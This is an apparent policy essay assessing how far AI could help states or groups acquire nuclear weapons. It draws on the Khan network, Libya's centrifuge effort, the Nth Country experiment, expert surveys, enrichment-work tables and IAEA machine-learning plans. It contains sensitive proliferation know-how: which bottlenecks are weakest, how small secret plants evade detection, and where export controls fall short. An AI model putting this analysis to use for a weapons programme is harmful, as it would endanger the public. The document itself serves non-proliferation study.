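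Lackner and Zarka's April 2025 report in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* concludes that AI will mainly improve existing methods and make ordinary criminals more capable. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to enable substantially new kinds of attack, but that this could change. They also point out that counterfeits were common long before AI. In a 1990 US government study, more than 60 per cent of the country's operating nuclear plants had, or were suspected of having, counterfeit or non-conforming parts.

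False paperwork is the use of AI with the most evidence behind it. Lackner and Zarka cite a 2022 press investigation that found companies, including one that worked for a police department in Texas, using AI-generated pictures of employees who did not exist. In 2024 a North Korean hacker used a deepfake to get a job at KnowBe4, a US security training firm, despite video interviews and background checks. These cases show that AI-made identities can fool organisations. Lackner and Zarka expect the same methods to be used to forge test results or quality certificates for nuclear parts, but they give no example. The Khan network managed with a cover story about oil and gas, so better forgeries would matter most against exporters and officials who check carefully.

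AI could also make suppliers easier to find. Companies already sell AI tools that map supply chains, and customers have used them to trace cotton to suppliers that use forced labour. A weapons programme could presumably use similar tools to find an obscure manufacturer, but Lackner and Zarka report no case of this. They also warn that employees of nuclear companies may leak useful procurement data by entering it into commercial AI systems. If 30 other Malaysian firms really could have replaced SCOPE, finding a manufacturer was not Libya's main problem. A small group of middlemen might gain more from software that handles correspondence and quotations in many languages, because they could then approach more firms without hiring more people.

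AI's usefulness in finding substitutes for controlled parts is more speculative. Montgomery suggests that AI could help a state develop prototypes of centrifuge components more quickly, but cites no test of this. Building even a good design would require materials, machines, repeated trials and the tacit knowledge that engineers gain from practice. If Kemp is right that a basic centrifuge needs no controllable materials, AI would make little difference to whether a state could obtain parts for one. It might help more if the state wanted a better machine and could not import what the usual design requires.

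**3D printing**, or additive manufacturing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. According to Montgomery, printers can make some components of the systems that produce fissile material, but they work slowly and have trouble with large parts. People also have to prepare and finish the parts by hand, and engineers know less about how printed metal behaves than about conventionally machined metal. Citing a 2017 assessment, Montgomery writes that there is no evidence so far that printing has increased the risk of proliferation. That assessment is now old, but some of the obstacles are physical. Printing requires special metal powders, some of which already need export licences, and it does not reduce the heat that a running centrifuge plant gives off.

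Digital files are much easier to move than physical parts. In 2008 the IAEA expressed serious concern that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form. NSG controls cover transfers of technology as well as goods, but customs inspections cannot catch a file sent by email. Montgomery proposes licensing exports of the specialised printers that can make large, complex parts, which would at least give officials a physical object to control.

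### Software that looks for suspect trade

AI could also help enforce these controls. Licensing officers could use it to compare an application with thousands of earlier ones, customs officers could use it to spot cargo that does not match its description, and banks could use it to notice when a small trading company is paying for equipment it has no reason to own. Lackner and Zarka recommend AI tools for detecting forged credentials and mapping suppliers, but they report no measurements of how well such tools work for this purpose.

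Montgomery reports that researchers at the Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States used machine learning to look for signs of proliferation in news articles. According to their 2021 report, it failed to identify known risks. This is weak evidence about what is possible now, because language models have improved greatly since then and news articles differ from trade records. But it is a measured result, and most claims made for such systems are still forecasts.

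Illicit orders are so rare that even an accurate screening tool can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a country receives 100,000 licence applications a year, of which 20 are for a secret weapons programme. A tool that catches 90 per cent of the illicit orders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones would raise about 1,018 alarms, of which 18 would be correct. The tool would still help, because officers could closely examine about a thousand applications instead of 100,000. But for a bank that screens tens of millions of payments, the same error rate would produce hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

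A false alarm can do much more harm than wasting an officer's time. Montgomery contrasts two orders for aluminium tubes. North Korea's proved a good indicator of its centrifuge programme. Iraq's tubes were for rocket motors, but before the 2003 invasion the US government cited them as evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Both purchases were real, and analysts needed other evidence to work out what the tubes were for.

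Screening software might have detected that the cargo on the BBC China did not match its description, but it would have needed records from Malaysia, Dubai and the ship's owners. Libya later gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments to the network, so there was a financial trail. Following it would have required banks in several countries to share their records, and governments to agree in advance to let them. Where a country does not require a licence, the software has no application to examine.

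## How much of the difficulty is knowledge that AI could supply?

Libya had money, a supplier who knew centrifuges, and machines that arrived from abroad already assembled. It still took about three years to run one successfully, so it lacked something other than parts. An AI model could now supply much of what was missing if that was the kind of information found in manuals and journals, but AI's contribution is harder to judge if Libya lacked practical skill or competent management.

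Specialists broadly agree that no single secret prevents others from building a nuclear bomb. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, makes this point in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme, understood before the first test in July 1945 that others would learn the physics. Parts of the design and manufacture were complex, but the scientists had no particular reason to think that a determined state would fail. Specialists disagree about how long the complex parts would take different actors.

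### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s, US analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state might acquire nuclear weapons next. In spring 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how far such a country could get using published information. It assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible nuclear weapon". A few such weapons were supposed to give a small nation real influence in its foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

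The National Security Archive (2025) describes the experiment's rules from declassified records. The physicists could use only open literature, with unclassified computing and technical support. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions would not show the physicists they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three, though the physicists put in only about three person-years in total. They chose a plutonium weapon, partly because it was the more interesting problem, but acknowledged that they could have finished a uranium design much sooner. Two reviewers remarked that a government might care more about quick results.

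After a hypothetical test in April 1967, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told the physicists that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order as Hiroshima. A State Department briefing notice described the design as workable.

This verdict warrants caution. Most of the reviewers' critique is still secret, and the Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubted the participants' confidence. The physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report discusses possible security leaks they came across there and in the open literature. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

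Even if the design was sound, a country would still have needed plutonium to build the weapon. The project's report estimated that an Nth country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium to produce 50 kg, a little over six significant quantities. These would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run at the prices of the time, and would need several hundred workers. An AI model that did all of the physicists' work would have saved three person-years, but the country would still have had to build, staff and run these facilities.

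Experienced designers also had to tell Dobson and Selden that their design would work, and a real Nth country would have had nobody to ask. The two men thought their design was credible without a test, but Livermore's own history is a reason for caution. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, recounts that the laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything its older rival, Los Alamos, had written down, yet its first two nuclear tests failed. One did not knock over the tower that held the device. Livermore had deliberately tried unfamiliar designs and materials, so a country that copied a proven weapon would have better odds. But Livermore's staff also had the advantage of being well-funded professionals with access to classified documents.

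### Skill that documents cannot carry

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people have not put fully into words, and perhaps cannot, so documents and computer files do not pass it on. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is the usual example. In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued that making nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge. They concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb, because if the people with the skills died without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat much of the original work.

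*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) explains that part of their evidence came from interviews with nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. Few people had that judgement. According to Dennis, the American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

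The rest of the evidence is historical. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Dennis adds the case of Pakistan, which reportedly received a weapon blueprint and enough HEU for two bombs from China in 1982. He thinks this hardly speeded up its programme.

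These cases are less decisive than they first appear. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so the time needed to produce material might have determined the date of its first test even if copying the design had been easy. The American designers were also maintaining and refining an advanced arsenal, which demands far more than making one crude weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and say that nothing in their research rules out a crude device built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. South Africa's programme took this approach to some extent. MacKenzie adds in his book that newcomers can learn from earlier programmes how hard the task is, and can draw on skills from civil nuclear power and conventional arms industries.

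Dennis's conclusion is more modest and easier to defend. A programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but the lack will not stop it. He also points out that skills can stop being tacit. A common method of copying DNA once worked only in laboratories that had one gifted technician, but researchers can now buy a machine for it. If AI can do something similar for the skills a weapons programme needs, the delay Dennis describes will shrink. However, the DNA machine was profitable to sell because many laboratories wanted to copy DNA, and there is no such market for skills peculiar to nuclear weapons.

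### Programmes that fail from within

A nuclear weapons programme with money and good scientists can still fail to progress if it is badly managed. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argued that bad management explains why programmes became slower even as the technology grew older. By his count, successful programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, while later ones took about 17. Many of the later attempts were in states whose leaders ruled through personal loyalty rather than settled institutions. Hymans argues that such leaders interfere in technical decisions and undermine the professional independence scientists need to find and correct mistakes.

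Despite its oil money and foreign equipment, Iraq had not produced enough material for a single weapon by the 1991 Gulf War.

Alexander Montgomery, who considers the spread of centrifuges a success for non-proliferation, also argues in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that foreign nuclear assistance can impede a programme. Libya shows how this might happen. Engineers who receive a finished machine have not had the failures that would have taught them why it breaks. More recently, according to Allison and Herzog's summary of his view, Montgomery has suggested that states may also struggle to absorb emerging technologies such as AI, for the same reasons they failed with older equipment.

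Management cannot explain the whole slowdown. Governments tightened export controls after 1974, and bombing and sabotage set some programmes back. Some governments may have gone slowly on purpose, to keep the option of a weapon without facing the consequences of building one. Pakistan and North Korea built weapons, though neither is an obvious example of a country with settled institutions. With so few programmes to compare, reclassifying one or two cases could change the averages considerably.

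If Hymans is even partly right, however, better technical advice would not have rescued the worst programmes. An engineer might learn from an AI model that a process will never work, but the engineer must still dare to report it, and a minister must be willing to listen. AI could reduce this problem if it let a much smaller team do the work, because there would be fewer people to mismanage. AI would not help a leader whose staff enter false results into the system.

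### What specialists expected in 2025

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to ask specialists about AI's effect. The year-long study, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, and sent out a survey of about 150 questions on each stage from research to delivery, then held a workshop to discuss the findings and build scenarios. Most of the nuclear questions drew between 20 and 42 answers.

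The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Most thought it could help with simulation and modelling where good data exist. They saw some potential for it to improve enrichment processes and diagnose faults in them, but expected data shortages and the complexity of the work to limit this. They were sceptical about its value for the most specialised components. Many thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers. Bajema and Zarka conclude that states with their own expertise and resources stand to gain most, because they can build custom models, train them on classified data and recognise a wrong answer.

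An appendix on trends complicates that conclusion by suggesting that AI could matter more to countries newly seeking nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which have already optimised their designs. The two findings are compatible if AI only helps those who are able to use it and still have something to learn. Poor states and small groups lack the ability to use it, and established nuclear powers have little left to learn. If so, AI would make the largest difference in industrialised states that have never built a weapon.

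A survey like this can show what informed people believe and where they disagree, and their reasons are useful, but it cannot measure how much time AI would save. The number of respondents is also small. If 60 per cent of 20 respondents agreed with a statement, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way, and with 42 respondents it would still be about 15. These margins assume a random sample, but the researchers deliberately favoured people who advise governments, mostly from the United States and its allies. The published overview mostly uses phrases such as "most respondents" instead of percentages.

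The study is also dated, because it came out in September 2025 and its respondents were judging earlier models than those of 2026. One of its main arguments is that public models often produce plausible falsehoods that a novice cannot detect, but that argument weakens as models become more reliable. Bajema and Zarka anticipated this, warning that people used to the slow pace of nuclear technology could become dangerously complacent about AI. They added that the need for human skill might shrink quickly if models came to match human knowledge in every field or to control capable robots.

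### The case that general-purpose AI is different

Allison and Herzog think AI could soon supply specialist knowledge to a weapons programme. They argue that it would come from general-purpose models, because the market for a model built for weapons programmes is too small to interest any company. Companies compete to make general-purpose models good at all of mathematics, programming and science, and a model trained to discover drugs also acquires abilities that a weapons programme could use. A general-purpose model could guide less experienced staff through work that once required a specialist. In their worst case, leading systems rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. They acknowledge that the expertise of the 2025 models was often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's.

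Allison and Herzog also answer Montgomery. Weak programmes failed with earlier technologies partly because each machine needed its own experts. People everywhere already use commercial AI, so a government can expect to find citizens who know how to work with it. Allison and Herzog compare them to Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists, who became the core of its military drone operations. A government that once thought a bomb too complicated might then decide to try building one.

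The reply is persuasive about adopting AI but less persuasive about the skills AI is supposed to replace. Drone racers had spent years flying the kind of machine the army needed, whereas using a chatbot at work doesn't teach anyone to run a centrifuge. The comparison would be closer for a country whose engineers already work with fast rotating machinery or radioactive material, which again points to industrialised states.

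### Problems a computer can check

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of work as the same. For some problems, a computer can quickly tell whether an answer is right, such as whether a program passes its tests or an attack gets into a network. A model can then try many times, with little lost when it fails, and keep what works. AI advanced especially fast on such problems in 2026, in mathematics, programming and computer security. An expert surveyed in 2025 could easily have thought that GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the Zero Energy network was many years away.

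A weapons programme includes plenty of this work, such as writing control software for a plant. AI could become more than a convenience there, because it could give a state short of programmers and analysts the equivalent of a large staff.

A simulation of a physical process is only partly checkable, because a program may run perfectly and still be wrong about how a material behaves. Dennis reports that between 10 and 30 per cent of US nuclear tests served to check the laboratories' computer codes rather than a particular weapon, and that designers were often happy if results came within 25 per cent of their predictions. AI could write a sophisticated simulation for a newcomer, but without a similar record of tests, the newcomer would not know how far to trust it.

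In hands-on work, engineers must test an answer with a physical trial, which may take weeks, use up scarce material and fail for reasons nobody can explain. Kemp's estimate of two years to develop a simple centrifuge includes many such trials. Suppose, for illustration, that calculation and analysis take 9 of the 24 months, and building and running machines takes the other 15. If AI cut the calculation and analysis to one month and left the rest unchanged, the total would fall to 16 months, a saving of one-third. If AI also diagnosed failures so well that the engineers needed only half as many trials, the total would fall to eight and a half months, a saving of about two-thirds.

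The number of trials therefore matters most, and neither Allison and Herzog nor Bajema and Zarka measured AI's effect on it. A model can already read sensor data and suggest what to change next, which is much of what an experienced colleague does. But its advice depends on what the staff measure and record, and the hardest faults may involve something nobody thought to measure. Published accounts of specialised nuclear work also tend to leave out failures, so a model has less to learn from than it does in programming.

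Even impressive evidence from one field is a poor guide to another. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026, participants described AI models as "spiky", or very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They wanted evaluators to test people and the model together rather than the model alone. This is also the right test for tacit knowledge, because the question is how much sooner a model would help a particular team get a machine working.

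### What AI would add for different actors

A group of novices could learn a great deal from AI and still be far from a weapon, because it would lack fissile material and have trouble telling a sound plan from one that only looks sound. But missing knowledge is not a dependable barrier. Selden said decades after the Livermore experiment that a terrorist group could build a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". AI might reduce the technical skill the group needs. MacKenzie observed in the 1990s that if groups could simply buy fissile material, a great deal would depend on what knowledge they needed to turn it into a weapon. AI's help therefore matters most once a group has stolen fissile material and so overcome the strongest barrier.

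A state with little industry would gain more, because it has territory, time and the ability to hire people. AI could have helped Libya's technicians understand the documents they bought and find out why their machines failed, perhaps saving them a year or two, but it would not have supplied the parts they were waiting for. AI could help such a state buy more competently, but the state would still be unable to manufacture what it needs. If its leaders punish honest reports of failure, even the improvement in buying may be small.

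An advanced industrial state already has engineers who can do most of the work or learn to do it. AI would save it time and let it use a smaller team, so fewer people could reveal a secret programme. Bajema and Zarka are right that intent matters most here, since many such states could have built weapons and chose not to. If one of them changed its mind, its programme would probably succeed even without AI, but AI could shorten it and leave other governments less time to react.

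Iran does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Its experienced engineers could learn little about enrichment from AI, but they have lacked working plants since the 2025 strikes.

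## Which physical bottlenecks hold when expertise is cheap?

Even if an AI model could answer any question about enrichment as well as the best engineer, a government or group that wanted a weapon would still have to find uranium, build a plant and run it for long enough without anyone stopping it. How hard this would be depends heavily on what the government or group already has.

### How much enrichment work is left

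*Separative work* is the standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. It depends on the amount of uranium processed, its enrichment at the start and end, and how much uranium-235 remains in the waste. Better machines do the work faster but do not reduce the amount required.

The table shows how much separative work it takes to produce one significant quantity of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment.

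| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Separative work units | Share of the work from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,100 | 5,370 | 100% |
| Reactor fuel (5%) | 815 | 835 | 16% |
| Just below the HEU limit (19.75%) | 138 | 345 | 6% |
| 60% | 49 | 63 | 1% |

The first three rows come from *HALEU* (Carlson, 2024), a paper on new reactor fuels. The last row is based on *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026). Goldston calculated that Iran had used about 55,330 units to produce its 60 per cent uranium and would need only 564 more to enrich all of it to 90 per cent. That would yield about nine significant quantities.

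Most of the enrichment effort comes early because that is when most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 19 at 5 per cent enrichment, four at 20 per cent, and less than one at 60 per cent.

Published estimates of the share of enrichment work complete at each level vary with the assumptions about waste. Carlson assumes that an operator starting from reactor fuel discards a lot of uranium-235, which uses more uranium but saves work. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, assumes an operator who discards less and a final enrichment of 93 per cent. He finds that 71 per cent of the work is complete at 5 per cent enrichment and 97 per cent at 60 per cent. The pattern is the same in both calculations.

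Enrichment is a much stronger bottleneck for someone who starts from ore than for someone who already holds enriched uranium. Iran Watch estimated that one hypothetical plant would need about 16 months to produce a fixed amount of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium, about five months from uranium enriched to 5 per cent, and about two weeks from uranium enriched to 60 per cent. These times do not include building the plant. Easy access to expert advice would not change any of them much, but it would matter more to a state that already has enriched uranium, because few other obstacles remain.

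New reactors may increase the number of such states. Many proposed small reactors would use *high-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU), which is enriched to as much as just under 20 per cent. By Carlson's figures, a state that diverted HALEU would need less than half the separative work and about a sixth as much uranium as with ordinary fuel. He notes that the IAEA designed its routine inspections for fuel of around 5 per cent, and asks whether HALEU needs its own category. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that the US nuclear weapons agency was planning to ask the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study the risks. Carlson wrote in 2024 that large numbers of these reactors were still years away, so governments have time to set rules. Without such rules, the bottleneck will weaken even if AI does not help proliferators.

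### A chain with invented numbers

A simple model shows how knowledge and material interact. Suppose a group has a 0.3 chance of getting the knowledge to build a weapon, a 0.001 chance of getting the material and a 0.3 chance of assembling the weapon. These numbers are invented. The group has to succeed at all three, so its overall chance is 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.00009, or about 1 in 11,000.

| Invented case | Knowledge | Material | Assembly | Chance of success |
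|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without AI | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.009% |
| Group with perfect knowledge | 1 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.03% |
| Group with slightly better access to material | 0.3 | 0.0033 | 0.3 | 0.03% |
| Group with both | 1 | 0.0033 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| State with enriched stock, without AI | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.1% |
| State with enriched stock and perfect knowledge | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27% |

Perfect knowledge would raise the group's chance of success by a factor of at most 3.3, because the probability that it knows enough cannot exceed 1. Raising the chance of obtaining material from 0.1 to 0.33 per cent would have the same effect. Guards and accountants could easily overlook a change that small.

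The state's chance also rises by a factor of 3.3, but this adds 19 percentage points, compared with about 0.02 for the group. The same advice from the same AI model would therefore add about 900 times as much risk if the state received it. This figure depends on invented inputs, but it illustrates why an estimate of uplift means little unless we know who receives the help and what they already have.

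The model multiplies the probabilities as if the stages were independent, which is unrealistic because a group that is good at one stage is probably good at the others. Suppose that one group in ten is highly capable, with a 0.9 chance at both knowledge and assembly and a 0.01 chance of obtaining material, while the other nine have no chance of obtaining any. The average chance of obtaining material is still 0.001, but the average chance of success is 0.081 per cent, nine times the original figure. Perfect knowledge would raise the chance of success by only a ninth, because the groups that can get material already know most of what they need. AI would be much more dangerous if it made some of the other nine groups capable too.

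The model also leaves out how many groups try. If AI gave every group perfect knowledge and also raised the number trying from ten to fifty, the expected number of successes would rise about 17-fold rather than 3.3-fold. Bajema and Zarka give some reasons to doubt that so many would try. The experts they interviewed said that most non-state groups stick to methods they know, and conventional weapons are much easier to acquire, use and control. Incompetent newcomers might also give the police more to find. But an AI model that made the project look feasible could attract people who would previously have dismissed it.

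The most serious omission is that AI may also help a group obtain material. Better knowledge or better assembly can each raise the group's chance at most 3.3 times, while better access to material could raise it up to a thousandfold. Bajema and Zarka suggest that AI could help groups identify key staff and weaknesses in physical security, and help developing states find weak points in supply chains. Nobody has measured how much AI helps with procurement, recruiting insiders or cyber intrusion, all of which are ways to obtain material. An evaluation that tests only whether a model can answer technical questions covers knowledge but not access to material, where the possible increase is much larger.

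### The constraints one by one

The next table gives a judgement of how AI would affect each constraint on a state that wants to make its own HEU. The middle column covers the next few years, and the last covers a scenario with capable robots and automated factories.

| Constraint | Next few years | With capable robots and automated factories |
|---|---|---|
| Feed material | Leaves it alone | Leaves the need alone, makes mining and processing quicker |
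| Plant | Shortens design and fault-finding | Might remove the need for foreign suppliers |
| Power | Leaves it alone, but it is already weak | Leaves it alone |
| Visible traces | Reduces the number of people involved | Removes many more people and some purchases, but not the physical traces |
| Time | Shortens development, hardly changes enrichment | Shortens both |
| Skilled hands | Reduces the number needed | Might remove the constraint |
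| Money | Saves some salaries | Might reduce costs a great deal |

**Feed material.** AI cannot create uranium, but a state with its own deposits can mine the six tonnes it needs for a significant quantity, so this constraint mainly affects states without deposits and groups without territory. A state also has to convert the uranium into hexafluoride before enriching it. Iran Watch notes that building a new conversion plant, or starting up an undeclared one, would increase Iran's risk of detection.

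AI could shorten the design work for an enrichment plant, but would help less with manufacturing and testing. If Kemp is right that basic centrifuges need nothing exporters can control, a competent state could already manage both. For a weaker state, manufacturing and testing are probably the strongest constraint, because advice would not fix its poor workshops.

Electricity use is a poor warning sign of centrifuge enrichment, even when the machines are less efficient than modern commercial ones and need more power. Holdren puts the electricity use of modern commercial centrifuges at 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. At that rate, producing one significant quantity from natural uranium would take between 540,000 and 810,000 kilowatt-hours. Spread over a year, this is an average of 60 to 90 kilowatts, roughly what 50 to 75 American homes use. Electricity use was a much better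 sign when plants used gaseous diffusion, an older process that forced uranium gas through porous barriers. Centrifuges cut electricity use by more than 90 per cent, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* Better machines, rather than better advice, have therefore already largely removed this physical bottleneck.

Construction work and uranium dust are harder to hide, and AI does not change that. But it could reduce the number of people who might defect or talk by letting a smaller staff do the work.

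**Time.** AI could shorten the years of development before an enrichment plant opens. Once the plant is running, enrichment time depends largely on the separative work required and the number of machines, although software that diagnoses faults could reduce stoppages. Iran Watch assumes that every day of secret work carries some risk of discovery. If that risk were 3 per cent a month, an invented figure, other governments would have a 39 per cent chance of discovering the work during the 16 months of enrichment from natural uranium, 14 per cent during the five months from reactor fuel, and 1.5 per cent during the two weeks from uranium already enriched to 60 per cent.

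**Hands-on work.** AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that one engineer could do the work of many by handing most of it to AI agents and keeping tasks such as running experiments. Such a programme would need fewer specialists but would still need technicians, and it would be easier to rebuild after an attack. Iran Watch lists the loss of senior scientists, several of whom Israel killed in June 2025, among the constraints on Iran. If AI could supply part of what such scientists know, killing them would set a programme back less.

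**Money.** Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost of a nuclear weapons programme, although their appendix says lower infrastructure and personnel costs could drive adoption of AI. If Kemp's estimate of $20 million for a small enrichment plant is even roughly right, most governments could afford one. Aum Shinrikyo and Libya failed for reasons other than lack of money. Savings from AI would therefore matter mainly to poor states that were already competent, and there are few of these.

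### Robots and automated factories

Nearly every reason for confidence in these constraints depends on people having to do the physical work, which robots could change. Bajema and Zarka's respondents expected only incremental gains from robotics and 3D printing over five to ten years, mostly for non-nuclear components. The study's appendix is less cautious. It says that combining AI, robotics and additive manufacturing could overcome barriers of tacit knowledge, shorten timelines and reduce the space needed for production, but the study did not test these possibilities.

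Robots would have to learn through practice the skills that took human technicians years to acquire, breaking equipment and wasting material as people do. But a robot's skills could then be copied as a file, whereas a human technician has to train each successor. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb would no longer hold if the skills were stored in software. Export controls already struggle to stop files from crossing borders, and they would have to cover these files too.

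An automated factory that could make almost any precision part would weaken the plant constraint even more. A state that owned one would have little need to order from abroad, so intelligence agencies would see few of the suspicious purchases that exposed Libya. The state could also build more machines and finish sooner, since a plant with twice the capacity takes half the time. The factory would then become the constraint. Governments could license and monitor sales if only a few companies could make such factories or the robots in them, but licensing would do little if the factories were as common as machine shops are today.

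Even then, the state would need tonnes of natural uranium or a smaller stock of enriched uranium, and a building to process it in. Robots could remove the need for a skilled workforce and a chain of foreign suppliers, the two needs that most limit weak states now, but the separative work would still have to be done.

The consequences for non-state groups are harder to judge. A group cannot enrich uranium today because it lacks the plant, the staff and a safe place to work. Automated factories might one day replace the staff and supply the plant. The group would still need uranium and months of work on some government's territory, but its position would be more like a state's, whose main risk is detection. Stealing weapons-usable material would probably remain easier than enriching uranium for a long time.

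### Smaller plants and laser enrichment

Laser enrichment is the change in production technology that most worries non-proliferation specialists now. Precisely tuned light affects one uranium isotope slightly more than the other, which lets a plant separate them. The leading process is SILEX. On 1 December 2026, World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the US nuclear regulator had authorised Global Laser Enrichment to build and operate a SILEX plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The licence allows up to 6 million separative work units a year. The company has begun preparing the site but has not made a final decision to invest.

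The American Physical Society, which represents US physicists, petitioned the regulator to change its licensing rules because some new technologies could be "proliferation game changers", according to Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing*. The regulator licensed an earlier SILEX plant, in North Carolina, in 2012, but low uranium prices stalled it. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) set out the questions raised by the licensing dispute, including whether a smaller plant that used less energy would also be harder to detect, and whether the technology's Australian owner might take it to another country if the United States refused a licence.

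Recent assessments raise the same concern about detection. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant making slightly more than one significant quantity a year could be smaller than a basketball court. It contrasts this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a secret centrifuge plant could also be much smaller than a commercial one. By Holdren's figures, a large power reactor needs about 146,000 separative work units a year, which would be enough for 27 significant quantities, while a secret plant might make only one.

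NTI also worries that lower electricity use would make a laser plant harder to find. Lower use would add little to the difficulty, because a small centrifuge plant already uses too little power to stand out. Breakthrough Journal expects the electricity saving from lasers to be modest compared with the earlier saving from centrifuges.

The stronger concern is that inspectors and licensing officers know what a centrifuge programme looks like but may not recognise a laser one. *SILEX*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the IAEA's monitoring depends on signs that laser plants may lack. Centrifuges need unusual materials that governments control tightly, whereas lasers and precision optics have many civilian buyers, so an order for them is less suspicious. A new method could escape notice, as Iraq's obsolete magnets did. CSIS and NTI both recommend tighter export controls on specialised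 laser equipment. CSIS also wants detection methods designed for laser plants, while NTI suggests requiring states to report more of their laser work to the IAEA.

Both assessments treat laser enrichment as difficult. NTI calls it technologically demanding and expects high-powered lasers to remain hard for many states to acquire. CSIS judges the barriers "prohibitive" for non-state groups and worries mainly about states with advanced industries. South Korea has such an industry, but its scientists produced only a fraction of a gram of enriched uranium with lasers in 2000.

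AI could matter more for SILEX than for basic centrifuges, although CSIS and NTI do not discuss AI. The engineering details of SILEX are secret, so a state that wanted its own process would need to do lengthy research, much of it in calculation and control software. AI might shorten that research, but the state would still need experiments to show that the process worked. A SILEX plant also needs uranium hexafluoride, as a centrifuge plant does, so a state starting from ore would still have to mine and convert uranium.

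## Does AI help inspectors more than it helps those who deceive them?

If secret plants become smaller and need fewer suspicious imports, inspectors will have to recognise them from fainter signs scattered across more data. AI can help inspectors search that data quickly, but it can also help deceivers fill the data with convincing fakes. AI helps inspectors most at declared plants, where they have their own cameras and can check in person whatever the software flags. The public information that inspectors use to look for undeclared plants is where AI helps deceivers most, because anyone can add to it.

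### What the IAEA uses machine learning for

In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss how it could use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. According to its workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the agency was already using AI to rank open-source information and review surveillance footage. A year later it made AI one of six strategic initiatives for its safeguards department, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

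| Task | What people do without AI | What the software produces | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance footage | Look through it for movements of material | A list of moments worth viewing | In use |
| Satellite images | Compare pictures from different dates by eye | A map of what has changed | Early use and testing |
| Open-source text | Write search queries and read the results | A ranking by likely relevance | In use |
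| Declarations and plant data | Compare a state's reports with inspection results and sensor readings | A list of inconsistencies | Mostly planned |

In all four tasks a person decides what the output means. The workshop report rules out using AI to replace analysts and inspectors or to recommend safeguards conclusions. One of its reasons is that AI generates patterns without reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics that models did in 2026. But the case for human control does not depend on how capable the models are. States accepted inspection by an agency whose officials they can question and hold responsible, and they cannot do that with a program.

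The 2026 plan includes a request for outside help with process monitoring at advanced reactors that use liquid fuel or fuel pebbles. These reactors have no numbered fuel assemblies to count, so inspectors would depend more on sensor readings and software to interpret them.

### Reviewing surveillance footage

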